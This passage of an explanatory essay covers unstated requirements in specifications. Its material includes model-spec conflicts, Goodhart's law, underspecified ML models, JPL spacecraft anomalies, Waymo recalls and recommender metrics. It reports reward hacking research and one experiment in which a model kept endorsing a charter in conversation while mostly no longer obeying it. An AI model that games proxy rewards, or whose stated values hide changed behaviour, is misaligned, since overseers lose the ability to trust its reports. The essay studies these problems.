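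Different companies give their models different rules, so disagreement among all twelve need not mean that any one set of rules has a gap. The five OpenAI models give better evidence, because one published document governs them all. Where the five disagreed most, automated judges found that all of them failed to comply clearly with the document in 9.7 percent of cases, against 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. If five quite different answers all fall short, the fault may well lie in the rules, and on inspection Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did find principles that contradicted each other. However, the judges agreed with one another only moderately, partly because they read the same principles differently. The researchers also designed the requests to force a conflict, so the totals don't show how often users meet one.

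### Why stronger optimisation matters

A system that optimises weakly can have many gaps in its specification and cause little trouble. A robot that follows a painted line will reach lava only if somebody paints the line across it, but one that searches every possible path will cross lava whenever that saves even one step.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system optimises some of the things people value and ignores the rest. In its example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tell the system to maximise only the first two, which are easier to measure. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100.

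Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The starting total is 16. As the system raises revenue and engagement to 5 each, diversity and well-being fall to 5 each and the total rises to 20, so the designers have good reason to be pleased. But if the system continues to the limit, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being reach zero, and the total drops to about 14.1, below the starting total.

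Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If any of a missing attribute were left, the system could give up a little of it to gain more of an attribute that the objective includes. The proof requires the attributes to compete for shared resources, so diversity would be safe if the system could gain nothing by reducing it.

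A stronger planner adds pressure on all five routes. It tries more unusual paths, so it reaches more conditions where something that used to be constant no longer is. It also uses up the slack that kept two requirements from conflicting. For example, a robot with ten spare minutes can wait for visitors to pass, but it can't if its schedule is planned to the second. If the objective leaves some people out, the planner can save effort in ways that harm them, and each new permission gives it more ways to do so.

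*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training on a proxy pushes a system towards behaviour the proxy fails to measure, because high scores can be easier to earn that way. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that was rare before optimisation may become common after it. It adds that an incomplete score need not cause problems, because it may still rank the options correctly for a particular task.

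How far optimisation can safely go depends on the proxy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation grows stronger. Typically, it rises up to a "hacking threshold" and then falls. As optimisation approaches its limit, the highest scores will mostly be errors if enormous errors are common enough compared with enormously good outcomes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that further optimisation then becomes useless or, in worse cases, harmful. Early theorems on this question assumed that a proxy's errors were independent of the real goal, which is seldom realistic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and finds that doing so makes no essential difference when extreme values of both the error and the goal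 are very rare.

### Models that tie on the test

Learned models can leave the same requirements unspecified, even though nobody writes their weights by hand. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process **underspecified** if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. Held-out data comes from the same source as the training data, but developers set it aside for testing.

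Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In the standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. That rate is 0.3 when β is 0.5 and D is 5, and also when β is 0.4 and D is 10, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first predicts a peak of about 23 percent of the population infected at once, and the second about 40 percent. The forecasts diverge when the number of susceptible people, nearly constant until then, begins to fall substantially.

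D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values and the order of its training data. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly twenty times as large. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not predict its score on pixelated ones.

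This is only a loss of accuracy, but another of their experiments comes closer to an unstated requirement. They trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models all did about equally well on the test but differed widely in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company choosing among the 100 would probably have cared about these associations, but it would have had no reason to consider them from the test scores alone.

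Those models are obsolete, but newer networks show the same phenomenon. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, again varying only the seed. All ended with nearly the same training loss. Yang and Park then taught each network to compute the angle between two lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The typical network got 89 percent of new examples of this kind right. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent across networks.

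Yang and Park also traced the difference to the inside of the networks, where comparing their answers in the old setting would not reveal it. Copying a good network's internal representation of the cities into two poor networks raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 27 and 28 percent. Training a poor network to imitate the good one's outputs left its accuracy at about 7 percent, although the outputs came to match more closely. Developers also cannot avoid the problem by choosing the model with the top score. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined sets of 50 medical-imaging models and found that the ones with the best validation scores often did worse on the final test.

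With language models, researchers can now leave open something that looks much more like a requirement. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same stated preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or a liking for American things would explain these preferences. Earlier in training, each model had been trained on documents that gave a different one of these explanations, and each later applied its own explanation to subjects unrelated to cheese.

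*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) tested how robust this effect is. Models chose which of five ships to send on a trading run, either to maximise profit or to obey a charter of rules. In all 8,192 training examples, both motives led to the same ship. When the motives later favoured different ships, a model that had read about the charter obeyed it 90 percent of the time, and one that had read about profit chose the profitable ship 92 percent of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 percent, with cases where obeying the charter would have reduced profit and the right answer was the more profitable ship. The charter model's obedience fell to 13 percent. But it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so interviewing it would not have exposed the change.

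Prompts can also omit requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, including travel advice, and left half of them out of each prompt. In 41.1 percent of cases, the models still met an omitted requirement almost every time. For requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather, the figure was 22.9 percent. A developer's few trial runs are also least likely to test these requirements. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, large drops in performance were nearly twice as common for omitted requirements as for stated ones. An update can therefore expose a missing requirement even when the users and their tasks stay the same. The models in the study have since been superseded, and although newer ones would still have to guess at omitted requirements, they may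 guess better.

D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification by looking for disagreement among models trained the same way, but newer evidence shows that this check has limits. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions with details missing and sampled ten programs for each. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of gap. In those cases the model had settled on one reading of the task, often a wrong one. Developers who took agreement as a sign that their instructions were complete would miss the gaps in all of those tasks.

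### Is this only distribution shift?

This is partly the familiar problem of **distribution shift**, in which a system meets different data in use from the data it met in development. That description suggests collecting more data as the remedy, but more data from the old setting cannot show how much weight the missing requirement should have.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a system infers a reward function from human behaviour or comparisons, several reward functions often fit the data equally well, "even in the infinite-data limit". *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a stronger result for some kinds of data. Two reward functions can be indistinguishable in training, yet one of them can take any value wherever actions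 have different effects in the new environment than in training. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recounts how this problem has appeared in practice when researchers reused a learned reward in a new environment.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a direct clash between what works in the old setting and what works in the new one. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks improved its score on the test data, so any model trained for the best score would have learned to use them. If such clashes were the only cause of failure, identically trained models would all fail in the same way. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 failed in different ways, so some of them had learned something that carried over better, but their test scores did not show which ones.

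Even a small amount of training data can work well if it distinguishes the intended goal from a false one. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. If the cheese is always in the top left corner, a mouse that heads for the corner earns full reward, and no number of such mazes will correct it. With standard training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10 percent of mazes before the mouse reliably went for it. In a variant where the false goal was a dish, 1 percent of mazes distinguishing the dish from the cheese was enough. In the corner mazes, 1 percent was also enough for methods that selected the mazes where the mouse's score fell furthest below the best possible.

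Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that these methods need a correct score for the unusual mazes. The experimenters had one because they knew they wanted the mouse to reach the cheese, but developers with an unstated requirement do not. A search for bad results by the robot's own measure, deliveries per hour, would miss the bedside announcement because that delivery was a success.

Data from the new setting may also not be enough. It is enough for pixelated photographs, because a blurred dog is still a dog and anyone can label it. But a year of recordings from the hospital would not show how many minutes of delivery time a night's sleep is worth. Once someone has decided that, a small number of examples may be enough to teach it, since 164 examples changed which ship the charter model sent.

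## What have spacecraft and robotaxis revealed after launch?

Experiments can show how a missing rule stays hidden, but measuring how often such rules come to light requires records from machines in use. Staff at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds and operates robotic spacecraft, write an anomaly report whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if no part has failed. The reports therefore include cases where the software met its specification but staff still objected to the result.

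In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski analysed two sets of problem reports. The first held 326 reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers before their 2003 launch. The second held 189 reports from seven spacecraft after launch, including the Galileo mission to Jupiter and Cassini to Saturn, and covered only the problems that each project had rated most critical. They classified every report separately and then settled their differences. In 65 of the testing reports and 25 of the flight reports, staff had discovered something about the requirements.

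| What the staff discovered | How they resolved it | Testing | In flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing or incomplete requirement | They changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| An unexpected interaction between requirements | They changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Their own misunderstanding of a requirement | They changed the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Their own misunderstanding of a requirement | They changed nothing | 22 | 4 |

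Only the first two rows record new requirements. They account for 38 of the 326 testing reports (12 percent) and 18 of the 189 flight reports (10 percent). The two shares are not directly comparable because the testing set included minor problems and the flight set did not.

In the other 34 reports, the software met its requirements, but the staff had expected it to behave differently. One tester assumed that a component would reject commands it received while switched off, but the commands ran when the component restarted. On one spacecraft, the word "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover.

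Surprise alone is therefore weak evidence that a requirement was missing. In another test, a fault monitor sent redundant "off" commands. The software was again correct, but this time the team did not want the behaviour, so Lutz and Mikulski counted a new requirement. The two cases differed in how the people responsible judged the behaviour after investigating it.

In testing, engineers met nearly all the new requirements by changing the software. In flight, they more often gave the operators a new procedure, because changing software on a distant spacecraft is expensive and risky. For example, one craft had trouble when it sent two streams of data at once, so the operators adopted a rule to send one at a time. But such a rule works only if people remember it. Lutz and Mikulski point out that on a seven-year trip to Saturn, some of the people who know the reason for a procedure will have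 left before the craft arrives.

### New rules for old wishes

In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski looked more closely at the flight reports. Of the 189 critical anomalies, 44 led to changes in the flight software. Fifteen of these changes affected only the code, nine corrected the design without changing the requirements, and eleven added a requirement. The remaining nine included faulty patches and cases that the researchers could not yet classify.

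The researchers were surprised that changes after launch rarely resulted from a mistake in an earlier requirement. All eleven changes to the requirements added something new. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a message queue that overflowed when both a unit and its backup failed. The other four made the software compensate for hardware that had failed or had unexpected limits.

However, Lutz and Mikulski counted requirements on the software, which belong to the specification S in Jackson's scheme. A new rule for the software need not reflect a new wish about the world. When a cloud of debris temporarily blocked one spacecraft's view, engineers added rules for handling similar events. They had always wanted the craft to be able to determine its position, but had assumed that nothing would block its view. Similarly, engineers already wanted a spacecraft to have power before its solar panel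 was damaged. These cases are closer to false environment assumptions than to unstated requirements.

At least one of the eleven looks like an unstated requirement. The software on one craft switched off a component that had failed, as its designers intended. Analysts then realised that the two backups might fail in a worse way, in which case the craft should switch the first component back on. Any engineer would probably agree at once that the craft should use the least broken component, but the software had no rule for this. Like the exception for the ambulance in Hart's park, this is a requirement that people hold without having thought of it.

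The 10 percent figure therefore probably overestimates how often a critical anomaly exposed something the operators had never said they wanted. It also comes from one laboratory and seven spacecraft. Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how better requirements work could have prevented the eleven changes, because the missing rules concerned subtle and unusual circumstances. They still recommended that teams work through possible faults in advance. Even if a team decides not to write a rule for some unlikely failure, its notes will help whoever has to write one later.

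### Driverless taxis and written law

Spacecraft are subject to few rules except those their builders write. But legislators have already written down much of what they want from cars, so driverless cars should reveal fewer unstated requirements. Recalls by Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, provide a partial test of this prediction.

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles reports it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. The company writes the reports, including the explanation of what went wrong.

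The failures fall into three groups. A requirement was *missing* if no rule covered the case, *unranked* if rules covered the case but did not settle which took priority, and *unmet* if the car failed to follow a rule with a clear priority. An early recall involved an unmet requirement. It was obvious before any collision that cars should not hit gates, but in May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles that, according to NHTSA (2025), could collide with chains and gates across the road.

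Three later recalls are harder to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction zones.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 10 December 2025 | 6 May 2026 | June 2026, amended 2 July |
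| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Events | 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 | One, on 20 April 2026 | Six in Phoenix in April 2026; seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May |
| Remedy | New software | Narrower operating scope, with a final remedy to follow | A temporary halt to freeway driving, then new software and operational changes |

### A stopped bus and a rule about holding up buses

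In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and must stay stopped until the bus stops signaling. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, but some then drove on while children might still have been crossing.

The cause was a second rule, reasonable in itself, that Waymo's cars should not hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software classified a car as blocking one, the car moved. This rule had done no harm at stopped school buses until Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users are about to do. After the company released the new version widely in mid-September 2025, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove past to clear the way.

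In the first known case, on 22 September, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 miles per hour and then passed a school bus whose stop arm was still out. Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour in October, after noticing that cars were passing school buses more often. Between 5 and 17 November they sent out new software, which stopped the cars from putting the rule against holding up other vehicles ahead of the rule about waiting for a school bus. The company knew of no collisions.

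The new environment in this case was a software update. The streets and buses were the same, but the car's assessment of whether it was in the way of a priority vehicle, which had been constant, began to vary. Testing the new prediction method by itself might not have caught the problem, because the harm depended on how an older rule used the prediction.

The software had both rules but did not rank them. Everyone responsible would have ranked them the same way if asked. A waiting car does not delay a school bus that is loading children, and even if a car had been blocking a city bus behind it, the law would have required it to wait. Waymo accepted that its cars had been at fault. *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025) quotes the company as recognising that "our behavior should be better".

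### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to get through, but it only slowed down and kept going.

The car's sensors had worked, so a loss of accuracy alone does not explain the failure. The recall report describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, which suggests the software responded to floods, but too weakly for this case. The report does not explain why the car continued. Perhaps the software had no rule to stop when water might be too deep on a fast road, or perhaps it had one but gave more weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic.

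Of the three recalls, this is the most plausible case of a missing rule. Even so, the rule was probably missing only from the software, since the developers would surely have said beforehand that a car should not drive into water it cannot cross. They may not have had a view on the harder question of how sure a car should be that the water is shallow before it goes on. The answer depends on what is behind the car and whether it can turn round.

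Waymo narrowed the operating scope the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. This resembles the JPL operators' procedures, because the car's response to deep water did not have to change as long as the car never reached any. The protection depends on the accuracy of the forecasts and maps. NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

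### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Freeway driving exposed the cars to more situations in which something could go wrong.

In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo's cars failed to recognise signs announcing closed ramps and drove past them into construction zones on six occasions. The road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have kept the cars away without relying on their cameras. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them.

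On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. The company halted freeway driving again and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

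The Phoenix events are cases of an unmet requirement. The Bay Area events are harder to judge because "and/or" leaves the cause unclear. If the cars failed to detect the construction zone, they had the right rule but could not apply it. If they detected it and entered it to avoid another hazard, their software ranked the two hazards in the wrong order.

No fixed ranking of "avoid hazards" and "stay out of closed lanes" gives the right answer every time. A driver may be right to swerve into an empty closed lane to avoid a pile-up, but almost never to avoid a slow lorry. If people are working behind the cones, the danger ahead has to be much greater to justify entering. The developers therefore need to decide how much of one risk is worth taking to avoid the other. This is Hart's point about "due care", and it means that they may have left part of the freeway requirement undecided as well as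 encoding it badly.

### When the fix leaves the requirement unmet

A car can fail to meet a requirement for more than one reason, so an update that removes one cause may leave others.

The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had recorded 19 illegal passes of its buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. According to The Robot Report, five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars without the update, which did not reach every vehicle until 17 November 2025. Another case occurred in January 2026, after all the cars had been updated.

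The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of a robotaxi passing a school bus in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Shortly before eight on a clear morning, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The car stopped and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

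The update was meant to stop the software from putting the wrong rule first, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the software did so here. The car waited and asked for help. But the argument that the specification would satisfy the requirement now also depended on the assistant answering correctly, which did not happen that morning. In Jackson's formula, the failure came from W, the assumptions about the world, after Waymo had repaired S, the specification.

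On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said it had finished the update.

This shows that the requirement remained unmet, but the update may have helped. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query came nearly a year after that. If only slightly more than half of the incidents happened after the update was complete, the weekly rate would have fallen by around four fifths, but if nearly all of them did, it may not have fallen at all. A growing fleet, school holidays and closer attention from school districts would also affect the count.

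Waymo replied that it had received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence of improvement, but police do not cite every illegal pass, and according to Waymo's own report, the first known event led to no citation.

### The freeway ban

Something similar happened with the freeway recall. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

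The June update had therefore not made the fleet reliable, but it can't be blamed for every later event. Wilkins (2026) notes in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the autumn events involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system. The June recall covered only the fifth.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, starting 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and an incident on Interstate 280 the next day. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying that these came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" in response to the events of 18 May. Waymo said the construction-zone events caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway trips in its other markets too.

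The Associated Press reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo could meet the earlier reporting duties by stating what it had changed, but now it has to show that its cars stay out of construction zones.

The incident on Interstate 280 may come closer than any of the recalls to exposing a requirement nobody had given the cars. Police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them in all lanes, and a Waymo car tried to get past. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

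A car might drive on city streets for years without meeting a traffic break, in which a patrol car occupies several lanes at once. Its software may have had a general rule about giving way to the police but none about this manoeuvre. Whether the requirement was missing depends on how specific the general rule was. "Obey police officers" would probably cover a traffic break, but "stop for a police car with its lights on behind you" would not. Without knowing what Waymo had written, we cannot tell whether the rule was missing or the software failed to recognise what the police were doing.

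On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no software remedy for this problem yet, so it kept its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

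A human driver whom an officer has told to wait keeps waiting even if a lorry passes between them, though few driving instructors would think to mention this. If Waymo's software had no such rule, this is a clear case of an unstated requirement, like the dice in Wittgenstein's example. If the software had the rule but lost track of the officer, the requirement was merely unmet. The fix would look much the same from outside in either case.

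### Waymo's safety record

Waymo responds to such criticism by saying that its cars are safer overall than human drivers. Potter reports company figures showing that they have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injuries. Wilkins quotes a spokesperson who told Gizmodo that the November recalls were "standard steps" in testing and refining the technology.

The figures are Waymo's own, but even if they are correct, the recalls could still be justified. Crash rates are a proxy for safe driving. They do not count incidents in which a car passes a school bus or enters a construction zone without hitting anyone, so a fleet could improve its crash record while breaking these rules more often. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane events. Crash rates still matter when deciding how to respond to a fault, because taking the cars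 off the road could leave more people riding with worse drivers.

Human drivers are also a poor standard for driving around school buses. In the January incident in Austin, six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them weren't Waymo's. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally. The legal standard is zero illegal passes, but no large group of drivers meets it, and the recall reports don't specify an acceptable rate.

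People who agree on a rule can still disagree about what to do when cars break it. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Waymo refused in December 2025 and said it believed its updates were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. Both sides accepted that a car must wait for a school bus, but they had not agreed on how much evidence of improvement Waymo needed before its cars could keep driving near schools.

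## What have recommender systems revealed at scale and in new countries?

The companies that build recommender systems had to work out many of their requirements for themselves, often after release. Traffic law required drivers to wait for school buses long before Waymo existed, but no comparable body of law sets out what makes a good video recommendation.

A recommender system estimates how likely a person is to click on, like, comment on or otherwise respond to each item. It multiplies each estimate by a weight, adds up the results and puts the items with the highest totals first. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether someone would linger on a tweet for two minutes. Each action is a proxy for wanting to see the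 item, but people often click on things they don't value.

### YouTube's changing measures

YouTube has changed its measure of a good recommendation several times. Someone who spent over a decade building the system explains why in *On YouTube's recommendation system*.

| Measure | What went wrong | Requirement that became explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall popularity, in 2008 | Few people watched the videos on a "Trending" page that was the same for everyone | A recommendation should suit the individual viewer |
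| Clicks | People clicked on titles and pictures that promised something else | The video should be what the viewer expected |
| Watch time, added in 2012 | People watched videos that they later thought a waste of time | The viewer should not regret watching |
| Survey ratings | Some people were satisfied with false information | The video should not misinform people, even if they enjoy it |

YouTube illustrates the problem with counting clicks through the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show the match, but finds a person in a bedroom talking about it. The same thing happens with the next video. A system that counts clicks records each disappointment as a success. When YouTube added watch time as a measure, views immediately fell by 20 percent, but the company kept the change.

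YouTube's developers almost certainly held this requirement already. Like the person who objected to the dice, they would have rejected misleading titles at once if asked. They may have been less sure about regret, because a person who watches random videos late into the night has chosen each one. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation system had focused on satisfaction since 2016.

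Surveys cannot reveal the last requirement in the table, because a viewer who believes the Earth is flat may give a flat-earth video five stars. YouTube therefore pays people to judge videos' accuracy and potential for harm, and trains its system to imitate their judgements. In 2019 YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. In the United States, this led to a 70 percent drop in the time people spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

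This requirement was partly undecided. Nearly everyone at YouTube would presumably have agreed that the site should not promote false cancer cures, but the company acknowledges that people often disagree about what counts as misinformation, so somebody had to decide which videos were "borderline".

YouTube's account probably makes the history tidier than it was. By its own dates, the company was already keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011, before it added watch time. The Mozilla Foundation argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. Critics have blamed recommendations for leading viewers to political extremes, but Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

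### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a change to the News Feed, the personalised stream of posts that users see first. It would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching videos, which research had suggested was worse for their well-being. Zuckerberg expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

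Internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and staff feared people might eventually leave. According to Metz, a CNN reporter who also saw internal documents, the company came up with the plan quickly that December.

Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook also applied multipliers based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

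Suppose a feed ranks posts by expected points, leaving out the multipliers. A like earns 1 point and a significant comment earns 30, whether the comment is angry or kind. A friend's holiday photo has a 50 percent chance of getting a like from a particular user and a 2 percent chance of getting a significant comment, so its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.1. A provocative article has a 10 percent chance of each, so its score is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.1. The article ranks higher even though the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

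The change achieved some of its aims. People spent less time on Facebook, the number of comments fell more slowly, and users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. One of BuzzFeed's own posts, about things white people say, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Facebook's researchers concluded that giving so much weight to reshares had given angry voices more prominence.

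Publishers and politicians had also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 percent negative to 80 percent negative. Facebook could not have discovered this by testing the formula on old posts, because the parties had written those posts before adapting to it.

The points left out the requirement that people not attack each other. Facebook's executives would surely have accepted this requirement in 2018, and may have thought the word "meaningful" covered it.

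Some of the evidence for harm is weaker than the researchers' memos. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to complain. Hagey and Horwitz report that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook changed the feed. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused them, but the memos were about which posts the ranking helped to spread.

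### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared what a ranking system showed people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

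The results below compare the engagement ranking with the chronological one. They are in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference under engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own opposing side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
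| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In earlier experiments inside Twitter, people spent more time on the site when it ranked tweets for engagement. But Milli and colleagues found that people liked the tweets this ranking selected only slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, and liked its political tweets less. Both feeds depended on whom people followed, so that choice alone cannot explain the difference.

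The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected, ordered so that the ones the person wanted came first. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. A company that ranked by stated preferences might therefore find that it also wanted people to see civil opponents, which few users had asked for. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

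The experiment recorded each person's feed at one moment, so it cannot measure lasting effects. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political polarisation within three months. Twitter's ranking could still have failed to serve its users, because people can dislike what they see without changing their views.

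### Facebook in Myanmar

When Facebook entered Myanmar, its users there, their language and the law were all unfamiliar to the company. In 2009, fewer than 1 percent of people in the country had a smartphone or internet access at home. By January 2018, about 20 million people there used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet. Most mobile phones came with Facebook installed.

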